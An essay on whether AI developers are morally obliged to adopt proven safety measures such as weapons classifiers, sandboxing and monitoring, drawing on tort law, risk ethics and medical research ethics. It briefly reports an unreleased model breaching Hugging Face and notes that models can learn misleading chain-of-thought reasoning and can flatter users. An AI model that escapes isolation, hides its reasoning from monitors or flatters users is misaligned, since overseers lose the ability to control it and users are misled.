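# Whether AI developers are obliged to adopt available, proven safety measures

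## The question and the terms it uses

AI developers can lower the risk of harm from their systems in many ways, from choosing what a model learns to monitoring how people use it, but they do not use every technique they could. Whether a developer does wrong by leaving out one that works is a question in applied ethics. The question is fairly new for AI, but doctors who run trials, shipowners and manufacturers have long had to answer for precautions they did not take. Most of the worked-out arguments therefore come from medical ethics, tort law (the law of compensation for wrongful harm) and product safety.

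Suppose a company releases a general-purpose language model without a safety filter its engineers have built. The filter checks each request and answer, and blocks most requests for help with making weapons. It also adds a little to the cost of running the model and occasionally blocks a chemistry student's innocent question.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a filter of this kind in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. It was developed mainly against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. By Anthropic's own measurements, it adds about 1% to the computing a model needs and refuses 0.05% of harmless queries. The previous year's version added 23.7% and wrongly refused a further 0.38% of harmless queries. Two companies could therefore both fail to adopt a filter when the burden of adopting it would have been very different for each,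 so a judgment about one might not apply to the other.

### The possible verdicts

Deontic logic is the formal study of obligation and permission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* lists five statuses that an act can have in the traditional scheme: obligatory, permissible, impermissible, omissible and optional. Writers tend to ignore "omissible", which means not wrong to leave undone, but it matters here because the dispute is over whether a developer may leave out a proven safety measure. Hardly anyone would say that using one is wrong.

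If the filter is obligatory, the company does wrong by leaving it out, even though nobody there meant any harm. It is then accountable for the omission, most obviously to the people whom a weapon might hurt. If leaving it out is permitted, the company has done no wrong, and whether to include the filter is a product decision, like setting the price.

The filter might instead be supererogatory, meaning that including it is good but more than duty requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002) traces the modern debate to J. O. Urmson's 1958 article "Saints and Heroes", which argued that the old division of acts into obligatory, permitted and prohibited leaves out acts such as a soldier throwing himself on a grenade to save others, which people admire but nobody could have demanded. Typical definitions require both doing more than duty requires and a great sacrifice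 or risk to the agent, and a 1% rise in computing costs is very small compared with the soldier's sacrifice. Some philosophers also use the word for small favours and acts of politeness. A company could try to describe its filter as one of those, though the description poorly suits protection from a weapon. The company could still accept that omitting the filter might have terrible results, since the encyclopedia entry points out that leaving a supererogatory act undone can lead to a bad state of affairs without being wrong.

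Justification and excuse are judgments about the omission of the filter. A justified omission is not wrong, while an excused one is wrong but the agent is less to blame for it, or not to blame at all. *Justification as Excuse Plus* (2025) sets a strict test for justification. An act needs justifying only if there is some reason against it, and it is justified only if there are reasons for it that the reasons against it do not defeat. The company therefore needs to justify leaving out the filter, but not its choice of typeface. Suppose that the model is going only to a poison-control service that vets everyone with access, and that the filter would block a third of the questions its staff ask. These reasons may well prevail over the reasons for including the filter, in which case the company has done nothing wrong.

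Excuses are harder to define. According to Bruno (2022), in *Being Fully Excused for Wrongdoing*, most philosophers have thought that an agent is fully excused for an act if and only if the act was wrong and the agent is not at all culpable for it. (Partial excuses reduce the blame without removing it.) Commonly proposed excuses include ignorance, duress and compulsion. Bruno's example of duress is Dudley, a grocer who fires a good employee because mobsters will beat him up if he doesn't. For Dudley to have an excuse rather than a justification, the threat has to fall in a "sweet spot", where it is serious enough to remove the blame but not so serious that it makes the firing right. To be excused in the same way, a company that leaves out the filter because it fears being ruined by a less careful rival would have to face a threat within that range.

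Bruno doubts that such spots exist, and the argument starts from a case by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jill, a physician, has a patient with a skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which. She should prescribe A, even if C is in fact the cure. What Jill ought to do therefore seems to depend on what she can know. If that is right, ignorance can keep an act from being wrong, not just excuse it.

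Suppose the company tested its filter carefully, but an undetectable fault made the filter look useless. The company acted wrongly but has an excuse if duty depends on the facts, and it did nothing wrong if duty depends on the evidence. *Justifications and Excuses* (2004) discusses the same puzzle of whether a reasonable but mistaken belief justifies or only excuses, and links this disagreement to one about how far justification concerns agents rather than their actions. The puzzle probably matters less to AI developers than to philosophers, because a developer can usually run the test, and one that never bothered to is not in Jill's position. Bruno notes that some ignorance is itself culpable and does not excuse.

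### What "available" and "proven" mean

A safeguard is any technique or practice that lowers the chance or the size of harm from a system. It is available to a developer if that developer can use it now, with the knowledge, licences and money it has or can reasonably get. A safeguard can therefore be available to one firm and not to another. For example, Anthropic's filter relies partly on a probe that reads the model's internal computations. A firm that runs its own model could build something similar, but a firm that sells an app built on another company's model usually has no access to those computations.

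A safety measure can also be "available" without being in common use. *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on legal responsibility for AI, quotes the American judge Learned Hand, who wrote in a 1932 opinion that a whole trade may be too slow to adopt "new and available devices". The devices in that case were radio receivers, which would have brought weather warnings to tugboats.

A safeguard is proven if adequate tests have shown that it reduces the harm in question under conditions close to real use. Proof comes in degrees, and for AI safeguards it is often weak. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks, finds little evidence on how well safeguards work across the varied ways people use AI systems. A single filter can also have better proof for one claim than for another. Anthropic counted one of its filters' wrongful refusals in a month of ordinary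 traffic, but to assess the filter's resistance to misuse, it relied on testers who tried to break it.

People also run together several things that a developer might fail to do:

- It may not use a safeguard that it has. The company in the opening case did this.
- It may not license or copy a safeguard that others have. The design of Anthropic's filter is public, in the conference paper *Constitutional Classifiers++*, so a rival without a filter could try to build one from the description.
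- It may not research a safeguard that does not yet exist. A developer might have declined, for instance, to look for a cheaper filter when the only known one added nearly a quarter to computing costs.

The duty discussed here covers only safety measures that a developer already has or could license or copy. A duty to research new measures needs a separate argument, because nobody can have tested a technique that doesn't exist yet, and a duty to invent has no obvious stopping point.

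### Kinds of AI safeguard

Developers can filter training data before a model is finished. They remove material that would teach dangerous skills, such as virology papers if the worry is biological weapons, so that the model never learns those skills. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this works against some unwanted capabilities, and works better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. But sorting huge collections of text in many languages is expensive, and the filters make mistakes. Whether a document is harmful can also depend on the context.

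The company in the opening case left out classifiers that screen requests and answers and block disallowed exchanges. To save money, Anthropic's version runs all traffic through a very cheap check and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more expensive one.

Marking generated content means adding a watermark (a hidden pattern in the text, image or video) or metadata (a label attached to the file). Either can show that the content came from an AI system, and sometimes which one. Marking helps people recognise generated content but does not prevent anyone from making it, and a determined person can often remove or forge the mark.

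Sandboxing, or isolating test environments, keeps a model under test away from systems it could damage. This matters most for agents, which are models that carry out tasks on computers instead of only answering questions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company restructured its research systems after one of its unreleased models breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Virtual machines now separate the model's work from the underlying computer, and network barriers cut the whole cluster off from the internet. Isolation also prevents an agent from doing some of the tasks people want it for.

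Monitoring means watching a system while it runs. A developer can watch users and close the accounts of those who misuse the model. It can also watch the model, for example by reading its chain of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce before an answer. OpenAI took the Hugging Face breach as a reason not to rely on sandboxing alone, and reports that it now monitors all internal deployments in which a model can use tools. However, chains of thought are not always reliable. If developers train a model to produce harmless-looking reasoning, it can learn to write misleading reasoning.

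Each of these safeguards has gaps, so developers tend to layer them. This makes it harder to judge a single omission, because a developer that leaves out one safeguard can reply, sometimes correctly, that the others already cover the danger. The company in the opening case could truthfully say this only if something else in its system blocked the same requests.

### Developers, models and frameworks

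A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. This usage follows *Frontier AI regulation* (2023), which applied the term "frontier AI" to highly capable models that might be dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Definitions of the frontier vary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses legal thresholds for computing power, while the company's older risk policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, does not depend on them.

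The older policy is an example of a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which safeguards it will apply at each level of model capability. In the 2025 version, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model at the "High" level until it has sufficiently minimised the risks, and at the "Critical" level it also requires safeguards during development. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it was rewriting the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. At least 12 companies had published or announced safety frameworks by late 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), and many of the measures in them are voluntary. A developer's promise may add to its duties, but it is much less plausible that a developer could remove a duty by leaving it out of its own policy.

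An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are available for anyone to download. The developer cannot add safeguards to downloaded copies or enforce the ones it shipped with them. For example, a classifier on the developer's servers has no effect on a copy running on someone else's machine. Filtering the training data does affect downloaded copies, because they also lack the removed knowledge, although a user may try to restore it by further training. The safeguards available to a developer therefore depend on how it chooses to release the model.

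*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) checked the documentation of open-weight models for five categories of safeguard and found sparse reporting on most of them. For instance, the documentation rarely mentioned resistance to tampering, although such models are known to be vulnerable to it. These gaps do not necessarily mean that developers did something wrong. A developer may have used a safeguard without documenting it, had one but not applied it, or not adopted one that others had, or nobody may have a good one yet.

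### The conditions of a duty

Anyone who holds that the company in the opening case acted wrongly has to defend six claims. The company can contest any of them, with different results. If there is no ground for a duty, the company violated none, whereas competitive pressure might only excuse a violation.

1. Ground. Something has to make the safeguard a duty and not merely a good idea. A serious obstacle is the nonworseness claim, which holds that an act cannot be wrong if it leaves everyone affected at least as well off as a permitted alternative, such as not acting at all. Medical research is the best place to examine it, because a trial with poor protection may still leave its participants better off than no trial.
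2. Proof. The evidence that the safeguard works has to be strong enough to bind a developer who would rather wait for more.
3. Cost. The burden must not be large enough to defeat the duty. British safety law has a demanding test for this, gross disproportion, under which a firm may omit a precaution only if the cost far exceeds the benefit.
4. Custom. The duty has to survive the reply that hardly anyone else takes the precaution. Custom is what most firms in a trade in fact do. The standard of care is the level of protection that a person can claim, in medicine or in law, and it may be higher.
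5. Competition. A developer may argue that if it is careful it will lose its place to others who are not, so that its restraint protects nobody. Some safety frameworks already tie a company's safeguards to what its rivals do.
6. Shared responsibility. Somebody in particular has to owe the safeguard. When many people contribute to an outcome, it is difficult to say who is responsible for it, which philosophers know as the problem of many hands. A related difficulty arises when a safeguard protects people only if the whole industry adopts it. One developer might then owe just its fair share, meaning what it would owe if all the others did their part, or it might owe more because they don't.

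## Three grounds for a duty to use a safeguard

The company that left out its weapons filter might owe people that filter because its product endangers them, because it could protect them cheaply, or because they depend on the company. These reasons overlap, but they cover different people and can justify different amounts of spending. A company that can rebut one of them may still be unable to rebut another.

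### Exposing people to avoidable risk

The argument from harm runs like this:

1. By releasing its model without the filter, the company exposes people to the risk that someone will use the model to make a weapon and hurt them.
2. The company could avoid much of that risk by releasing the model with the filter.
3. Exposing people to a risk that one could avoid wrongs them, unless one has a good enough justification.
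4. So the company wrongs the people it exposes, unless it has a good enough justification.

Philosophers mostly dispute the claim that exposing people to avoidable risk wrongs them, though it has plenty of intuitive support. Sven Ove Hansson, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk, imagines someone throwing a brick from a high building without checking that nobody is underneath. That is different from aiming at a person, but most people would still think it wrong, even if the brick landed on an empty pavement. In another example, nobody reinforces a bridge that has a 50% chance of collapsing under a single heavy load, and the bridge holds. A theory that judged decisions only by their outcomes would call the decision not to reinforce it right, which Hansson takes to be contrary to common intuition. By the same reasoning, the company couldn't defend its release by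 pointing out a year later that nobody had built a weapon.

This intuition is hard to turn into a right. The political philosopher Robert Nozick asked in 1974 how probable a harm must be before imposing the risk of it violates someone's rights. If any probability is enough, nobody may drive a car in a town where other people live. If there is a threshold, it has to be specified, and Nozick thought that a threshold fit poorly with a tradition in which stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. An alternative is to let people infringe the right as long as they compensate for it. *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* finds serious practical problems with that too, and concludes that the right seems untenable unless someone can supply an adequate threshold. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, is more hopeful, and thinks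 that earlier attempts focused too much on the nature of rights and that the solution is to distinguish two conceptions of risk.

Hansson keeps the right but lets other considerations override it. On his view, a person may be exposed to a risk if it belongs to a fair system in which people accept risks from one another and she herself gains from that system. For example, I may put you at risk by driving because you may do the same to me. Someone who never uses a chatbot might still benefit from chatbots, for instance if they help chemists find new drugs, so releasing the model could pass this test. Leaving out the filter is much harder to justify this way, because she would get nearly all the same benefits with the filter in place.

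Hansson's condition concerns the whole system of risks and benefits, though, and a system can work to someone's advantage without every risk in it being as low as possible. *Rights, risks, and residual obligations* (Hansson and Peterson, 2001) helps to fill this gap by arguing that people who impose a risk, even an acceptable one, are still obliged to pay compensation, keep others informed, go on learning about the risk, make improvements where they can, and take the matter seriously. Meeting these obligations is part of what makes the risk acceptable. A company that ignores a tested filter would seem to fail in its obligation to improve, and so to lose part of its justification for releasing the model.

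The paralysis problem is also less worrying for avoidable risks than for risks in general. A rule against driving with brakes one could have fixed still leaves everyone free to drive. But "avoidable" must here mean avoidable while still doing roughly the same thing, since drivers could avoid every risk by staying at home and developers by not releasing models.

A weapon also threatens people with a small chance of a very large disaster, and theories differ on how to weigh such a risk. Hansson compares a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person will die with a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people will. The expected number of deaths is 0.001 in the first case and 0.0005 in the second, so someone who minimises expected deaths must choose the second. A more cautious person might choose the first, to avoid any chance of fifty deaths. Someone who reasons this way should value a weapons filter more than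 the expected number of lives it saves would suggest.

It is also unclear why a risk needs justifying when nothing comes of it. Oberdiek argues in *The Moral Significance of Risking* (2012) that imposing a risk sets back a person's interest in autonomy, even if it never injures her. On this view, a drunk driver who gets home safely has still wronged the pedestrian she almost hit, because she briefly took away some of the pedestrian's safe options, much as someone does by laying traps where people might walk. Anthony Sebok, reviewing the article for Jotwell, a site for reviews of legal scholarship, doubts this explanation. Suppose I point a revolver with one bullet in six chambers at you while you eat dinner, unaware of me, and it doesn't fire. Your options are the same as before, so it is unclear how I affected your autonomy. A second reviewer on the site compares a gun that will kill you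 only if you sit still with a device that will kill you only if you move. The device closes off far more options, but the gun is plainly worse if you were planning to sit still. Both reviewers still think Oberdiek's idea may have merit.

This dispute matters little when the company is deciding whether to release the model with the filter, because nobody knows then whether harm will follow. The company has a reason to include the filter whether the wrong lies in the risk itself or in the harm that might result. The dispute matters more afterwards, if no harm has occurred and someone wants to complain.

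### Whether the developer only enables the harm

The company can reply that it never made a weapon and that the user did. *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm* (Woollard, 2019) discusses simple cases that philosophers use to test this reply. If Sue pushes a cart down a hill and it injures Bill, she does harm. If the cart is already rolling and she could put a rock in its way but doesn't, she allows harm. People disagree about the case where Sue removes a rock that would have stopped the cart. They are more likely to say that she does harm if she knows that Bill will be badly hurt and she could easily leave the rock alone.

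The philosophers Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland classify removing the rock as enabling harm, which they distinguish from doing harm and allowing it. On their account, an agent does harm if she performs an action relevant to the harm and a complete causal process links the two. She enables harm if there is a relevant action but no complete process, and she allows harm if there is neither. They also think people must sacrifice the most to avoid doing harm, less to avoid enabling it, and the least to avoid allowing it.

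How to classify the company's conduct depends on which part of it one considers. Leaving out the filter, taken alone, resembles not putting a rock in the cart's path. But the company also acted by releasing the model. Since the user's decisions come between the release and the injury, Barry and Øverland's account would probably make the company an enabler. Other accounts are more favourable to the company. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Philippa Foot counted enabling as a way of allowing harm. Woollard agrees, but thinks that some people who remove barriers do harm, as Bob does when he drives away Victor's car, which was about to shield Victor from a rolling boulder. It matters to her that the car is Victor's. The filter belongs to the company, so leaving it out is more like Bob driving off in his own car.

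But these cases probably understate the company's part, because Sue didn't build the cart. A model that writes instructions for a weapon supplies some of the means of harm, and if the company hosts the model, its servers produce the instructions. Woollard also criticises Barry and Øverland for explaining causal processes in terms of energy and momentum, because an online bank transfer can be part of an unbroken sequence too. A chatbot's answer might count in the same way. And the reply covers only misuse. When OpenAI's unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, no malicious customer was involved.

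One common response is that the company could foresee the misuse. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, a person who creates a risk remains liable when someone else's act falls within the scope of that risk. *Operational Agency* applies this rule to AI developers, though it accepts that a user's malicious prompt can sometimes supersede the developer's negligence as the cause of a harm. It argues that even then the developer may share liability for making a tool so easy to exploit.

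The law on this point is not settled. *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2009) discusses drivers who leave their keys in cars that thieves then take, hosts whose drunken guests drive home, and gun makers whose marketing arguably makes criminal misuse easier. It warns courts that the Restatement misstates the law on people who create the opportunity for someone else's wrong. So a moral argument about developers can't just take its answer from tort law.

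It also has to specify what the company must foresee. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments in which people judged users, developers and AI systems after harms such as a hacking incident. When participants rated what the developer could foresee, they may have been thinking of harm in general rather than that particular incident. This looser standard seems right for safeguards, because a filter targets a type of request and its maker doesn't need to know who will send one. The company in the opening case could hardly deny foreseeing such requests, since its own engineers had built a filter against them.

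Control matters as well as foresight. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) takes up the philosopher Luciano Floridi's proposal that everyone who causally contributes to a morally significant outcome is by default fully responsible for it, whatever they intended. Without some limit, this would make even the company's electricity supplier responsible. The paper therefore also considers whether a tool-maker could foresee the consequences and had the power to prevent them. Someone who writes a hacking tool that runs on other companies' language models has little power over what happens when a user later switches models, which weakens the case for blaming them. A company that hosts its own model can change the filter at any time. The developer of an open-weight model has this control only until release, which makes its choices before release more important.

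Oberdiek (2017) argues similarly in *Imposing Risk* that although people have always faced disease and natural disaster, they mostly create and control the newer risks of modern life, and so are responsible for them.

The company might add that the user would have found the instructions elsewhere. The encyclopedia's entry on doing and allowing harm describes Franz, an SS officer who tortures a prisoner to death when his colleague Hans would otherwise have done exactly the same. Hans's readiness does not make Franz's act any less wrong, but Franz does the harm himself. Barry and Øverland ask more of enablers than of bystanders because enablers create a burden that someone else bears, and they make an exception for harms with more than one sufficient cause. So if the company is merely an enabler, this reply has some force, provided the user really could have got equally good help elsewhere.

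### Easy rescue

A company that wins all these arguments about causation still has to face an argument that doesn't depend on them:

1. An attack with a weapon would do people very serious harm.
2. The company can make such an attack less likely, at small cost, by using the filter.
3. Anyone who can prevent serious harm at small cost must do so.
4. So the company must use the filter.

The best-known version of this argument is in Peter Singer's 1972 article "Famine, Affluence, and Morality". Someone who walks past a shallow pond where a child is drowning ought to wade in, even though this will muddy his clothes. Singer's strong principle requires people to prevent bad things whenever they can do so without giving up anything of comparable moral importance. His weaker principle requires this only when they can do so without giving up anything morally significant. T. M. Scanlon's rescue principle,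 in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), is closer to what most people believe. Scanlon holds that it is wrong not to prevent something very bad, or relieve someone's dire plight, if you can do so with only a slight or even moderate sacrifice.

The duty to rescue a child from a pond doesn't depend on who pushed the child in. Barry and Øverland call responsibilities of this kind assistance-based, as opposed to contribution-based, and they can require safeguards that the argument from harm doesn't cover. Suppose that an already suicidal man opens a chatbot. The developer played no part in his despair, and the model will not make it worse. But the developer has a tested feature that recognises the danger and offers him a crisis line, and it costs almost nothing to run. A developer that leaves the feature out resembles Sue when she watches the cart roll by.

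This duty applies more widely, but smaller burdens can override it. Foot and the philosopher Warren Quinn traced this to a difference between rights against interference and rights to aid, which are usually weaker. Quinn argued that if other people could injure you whenever they stood to gain more than you would lose, your body wouldn't really be yours. Frances Howard-Snyder has objected that this argument doesn't support favouring rights against interference in particular, since favouring rights that concern the upper half of the body would also give people some say over their bodies.

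James Rachels attacked the distinction between doing harm and allowing it more directly, with two cases. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones means to do the same to his own cousin, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him drown. Jones seems no better than Smith, and Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. If he is right, the duty to rescue might be as demanding as the duty not to harm.

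Quinn answered that the distinction concerns how much it takes to justify an act, and that unjustified acts of either kind can be equally bad. The police can justify entering your home without permission more easily than a neighbour can, but an unjustified police break-in is, if anything, worse. Jones has no justification, so he can be as bad as Smith even though ordinary rescuers may refuse sacrifices that ordinary drivers may not. This looks like the better account. If it is right, then when a filter adds 1% to computing costs, as Anthropic's newer one does, it may make little difference whether the company owes the filter as a matter of harm or of rescue. When a filter adds 23.7%, as the older one did, the company might have to pay for it if its product is doing the harm, but not if the company is only a bystander.

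The filter differs from the pond case in several ways. The child is one visible person in certain danger, whereas the filter slightly lowers a small risk to people whom nobody can name. The filter also burdens others, because it will sometimes refuse a chemistry student's innocent question. Imposing a burden on someone else is harder to justify than ruining your own clothes to save a child, although an occasional refusal asks very little of the student. A company could also face thousands of small rescues, each requiring little on its own. Some protections work only if many firms adopt them, just as vaccination depends on many people taking part, and one firm's share of the duty is then harder to settle.

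### Users who depend on the developer

The argument from role concerns a narrower group of people:

1. A developer invites users to rely on its product, and it controls how the product affects them.
2. The users can't check the product or protect themselves from the developer's choices.
3. Anyone who invites reliance under such conditions owes the people who rely on them care.
4. Care includes using available safeguards that have proved able to protect those people.
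5. So the developer owes its users such safeguards.

This does little to support the weapons filter, which mostly protects people who aren't users. A better example is a system that looks for signs that a chatbot has been reinforcing a user's delusions over several weeks. The user reads one exchange at a time and can easily miss the pattern, but the developer could find it in its records.

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) defends the claim that users can't protect themselves. It argues that expecting lay users to notice a system's inherent faults is often unrealistic, and that developers, who can foresee these faults, should not hand that responsibility to users. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) applies an ordinary duty of care to AI agents that make risky decisions for their users, such as an automated financial adviser. Under this duty, a developer who shapes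 an agent's attitude to risk must not expose users to unreasonable risks of harm.

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, goes further and argues that developers can be fiduciaries. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, exercises judgment over another person's central interests and must put that person's interests first. For Lange, this relationship arises from an undertaking, express or implied, to act in the other person's interest, together with that person's reasonable reliance on it. Control alone is not enough, since employers control their staff without being their fiduciaries. Developers make this undertaking through design. An assistant built for advice or companionship appears attentive and concerned, which encourages people to depend on it. The undertaking is stronger the more the assistant's purpose calls for trust, the more users disclose to it, and the longer they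 are meant to keep using it. Lange thinks a general-purpose assistant already meets these conditions when someone has used it for months and set it up with personal instructions.

Four duties follow, and each can bear on a safeguard:

- Loyalty forbids the developer to put its own interests above the user's. If it knows that its model flatters users and leaves this uncorrected because a correction would reduce engagement, it is disloyal.
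- Care requires competent and informed judgment, including a duty to find out. A developer that could detect a growing pattern of harm and doesn't look is in breach, even if it could not have prevented the harm.
- Candour requires the developer to tell users what they need to know to protect themselves, including any material change to the system.
- Good faith restricts the reasons for which a developer may revise a system that people already rely on. Preventing abuse is a legitimate reason, as long as it is the real one.

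A developer can breach these duties without harming anyone, just as a trustee who invests trust money in her own venture is in breach even if the venture succeeds. The role argument therefore avoids the difficulty that Oberdiek's critics raised about risks that never cause harm. Even a user who was not harmed can rightly complain that the developer did not look after her interests as it had undertaken to do.

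The duty of care requires only reasonable measures, but Lange doesn't let the developer alone decide what is reasonable. A developer that says monitoring would cost too much must submit its figures to reviewers with no commercial tie to it. Privacy can also limit the monitoring, unless the developer chose a private design to avoid knowing what monitoring would reveal. Lange is stricter about loyalty. A developer must eliminate a conflict of interest if it can, and otherwise keep the conflict from affecting its judgment. If it can do neither, it must stop the activity.

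*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) gives reasons to doubt that developers have such a role. Doctors share the aim of promoting a patient's health, and their profession has centuries of norms, proven ways to put principles into practice, and ways to punish members who break them. AI development lacked all of these. It was not a formal profession, its people came from many disciplines, and it had no equivalent of the patient, whose interests come first. Companies owed their main fiduciary duties to shareholders. Mittelstadt concluded that users could not trust developers to act in users' best interests, and thought it unacceptable that users had to depend on a developer's conscience or fear of bad publicity.

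This argument is about institutions and doesn't settle whether developers ought to have such duties. Lange's account also doesn't require developers to belong to a profession. Some fiduciary relationships, such as trusteeship, come with a legal status, while others arise from the facts of a particular relationship. Lange puts developers and users in the second group. The lack of professional rules could even strengthen the claim that users are vulnerable, because a developer designs the terms of the relationship and can change them, whereas doctors can't set their terms alone.

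Since 2019 the products seem to have changed more than the profession has. Mittelstadt's examples included systems for criminal sentencing and insurance, where the people affected were often not the customers. Many people now consult an assistant themselves, for months, about their work or health, which makes them much more like the developer's clients. De Freitas and colleagues (2024), whom Lange cites, found that the share of posts about mental health in a companion app's user community rose roughly fivefold after an undisclosed update changed how the companion behaved. The law has also changed. *Operational Agency* notes that the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. But this requirement is not a fiduciary duty to users, and Lange argues for that duty rather than presenting it as settled law.

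The weakest point in Lange's case is probably the undertaking. A company can say that a friendly tone is a style, not a promise, and its terms of service may say so outright. Lange answers that fiduciary law typically holds people to undertakings of this kind even when a contract disclaims them. This answer is more persuasive for a companion app, which appeals to users because it seems to care, than for a tool used once to reformat a spreadsheet. Lange also leaves out open-weight models that people run on their own machines. Any duty a developer has to those users would have to rest on harm or rescue.

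The duty to use a safeguard can rest on several grounds at once. For instance, watching for delusions protects people who depend on the developer from a harm that its own product may be making worse.

| Ground | Whom the developer owes | How much cost it can demand | What leaving the safeguard out amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Anyone the product endangers, including users and third parties | The most if the developer does the harm, less if it only enables it | A wrong to the people exposed, though philosophers dispute why when no harm follows |
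| Rescue | Any member of the public in serious danger whom the developer can protect, whoever caused the danger | Small, or moderate on Scanlon's principle | A wrong while the cost is small (on Scanlon's view, a wrong to the person in danger); above that, only a failure to do good |
| Role | Users who rely on a product that the developer controls | Whatever is reasonable given how much users rely on it; an unresolvable conflict of interest can require the developer to stop the activity | A wrong to the user, even if no harm follows |

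## What medical research owes its participants once protection is proven

Medical researchers can have a duty to protect participants on any of three grounds: harm, because they expose participants to risk; rescue, because they can often protect them easily; and role, because they ask for their trust. Even so, some researchers have planned trials in which half the participants would go without a protection that everyone involved knew worked. They usually reply that these people would not have had the protection anyway. A developer could defend a model without a safety filter similarly by pointing out that its users are better off than before the model existed.

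### The rule in the Declaration of Helsinki

The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of ethical principles for medical research, requires researchers to test a new intervention against the best proven one (paragraph 33). In a trial of a new malaria drug, for example, the comparison group should get the best proven drug, not a sugar pill.

Researchers may give participants a placebo, or nothing, if no proven intervention exists. *The Duty to Rescue and Randomized Controlled Trials Involving Serious Diseases* (Millum and Wendler, 2018) argues that even the duty of rescue rarely forbids this. If a proven intervention does exist, researchers may withhold it only if they have compelling and scientifically sound methodological reasons and the participants who go without it face no additional risk of serious or irreversible harm. A trial of a hay fever remedy might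 meet both conditions, but a trial that left people with untreated malaria would not, even if there were no other way to answer the scientific question.

The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki 2022-2024 Revisions* (2024) reports that the drafters considered allowing placebos whenever there was no "safe and effective" intervention, since nobody would want to give a comparison group a highly toxic drug just because it worked. They dropped the idea after commenters warned that people might misinterpret it. The placebo exception in the latest version therefore still depends on whether a proven intervention exists.

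The influential guidelines from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences have a similar rule. They let researchers withhold an effective intervention only if doing so adds no more than a minor increase over minimal risk. Haire (2021) points out in *The continued use of placebo arms in Covid-19 vaccine trials* that neither document refers to the local standard of care. A researcher can't meet the rule by showing that the nearest hospital doesn't offer the treatment either.

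### The zidovudine trials

In 1994, researchers reported that zidovudine (AZT) cut mother-to-child transmission of HIV from about 25% to about 8%. The women took the drug by mouth five times a day from the second trimester and intravenously during labour, and their babies took it as a syrup for six weeks. Many developed countries adopted the regimen, but it was too expensive and complicated for most poor ones. Researchers therefore began testing shorter courses in Africa, Thailand and the Dominican Republic, and in most of these trials some women received a placebo.

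Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe, physicians at the American consumer group Public Citizen, attacked the trials in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1997. According to Public Citizen's *Crucial Data Ignored in Justifying Placebo Studies*, their article covered 15 studies in which some women got no zidovudine, and the US government funded nine of those studies. Lurie and Wolfe did not object to testing cheaper regimens. The University Record's *Placebo-controlled trials on human subjects in developing countries draw criticism* reports Lurie's argument that the researchers had asked the wrong question. The researchers already had good reason to think that a short course would work better than nothing. They needed to find out whether it kept most of the benefit of the long course, which they could have learned by comparing the two. In a letter about the trials, Public Citizen pointed out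 that both US-funded studies in the United States gave every woman effective drugs, while only one of 16 studies in the developing world did.

The journal's executive editor supported the critics in an editorial, *The Ethics of Clinical Research in Third World Countries* (Angell, 1997). Angell compared the researchers' defence with one offered for the Tuskegee study, in which American doctors left Black men's syphilis untreated for decades. In both cases, defenders said that the participants would have gone untreated anyway, so the researchers were only observing what would have happened without the study.

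Varmus and Satcher (1997), the heads of the two American agencies behind many of the trials, replied that women at the study sites were getting no preventive drug. They also argued, in *Ethical complexities of conducting research in developing countries*, that a placebo design gives definitive answers about safety and effectiveness in the place where the study happens. Suppose 15% of babies catch HIV after a short course and 8% after the long one. A health ministry that can't afford the long course wants to know whether the short one is better than nothing. It is much better if 25% of untreated babies at that site would have caught HIV, but barely worth buying if only 16% would have. The untreated rate in an American trial can't settle this, because transmission varies with things like breastfeeding. Some critics suggested using local records of untreated mothers instead, which would have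 spared the women a placebo but given a less certain answer.

In February 1998, one of the placebo trials in Thailand found that a short course of zidovudine cut transmission from roughly 19% to 9%, and the sponsors of several other trials then stopped giving placebos. Another Thai trial, which Marc Lallemant and colleagues reported in 2000, gave zidovudine to every woman. At an interim analysis, 10.5% of babies in the shortest-course group had caught HIV, compared with 4.1% in the longest-course group, and the researchers dropped the shortest course. The critics were therefore right that a trial without placebos could teach doctors something useful, although it would not have answered the health ministry's question, as the defenders had argued.

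A definitive answer would not justify the placebo under the current version of paragraph 33, because HIV infection is a serious and irreversible harm. The defence also relied on an ambiguity in the word "available". Zidovudine wasn't available to most pregnant women in Uganda, but it was available to the sponsors, who could have bought it for the few hundred women in a trial. If a duty covers what the agent can reasonably get, the local health system's poverty explains why the research was worth doing but doesn't remove the sponsors' duty.

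According to the World Medical Association's *Background information on the Declaration of Helsinki*, the 2000 revision advocated placebos only where no proven intervention exists. Later versions allowed a limited exception for methodological reasons. In a later letter to the *Medical Journal of Australia*, Public Citizen blamed unnecessary infections mainly on governments that had been slow to introduce short courses of treatment, and much less on trial design.

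### Prevention in HIV and COVID-19 trials

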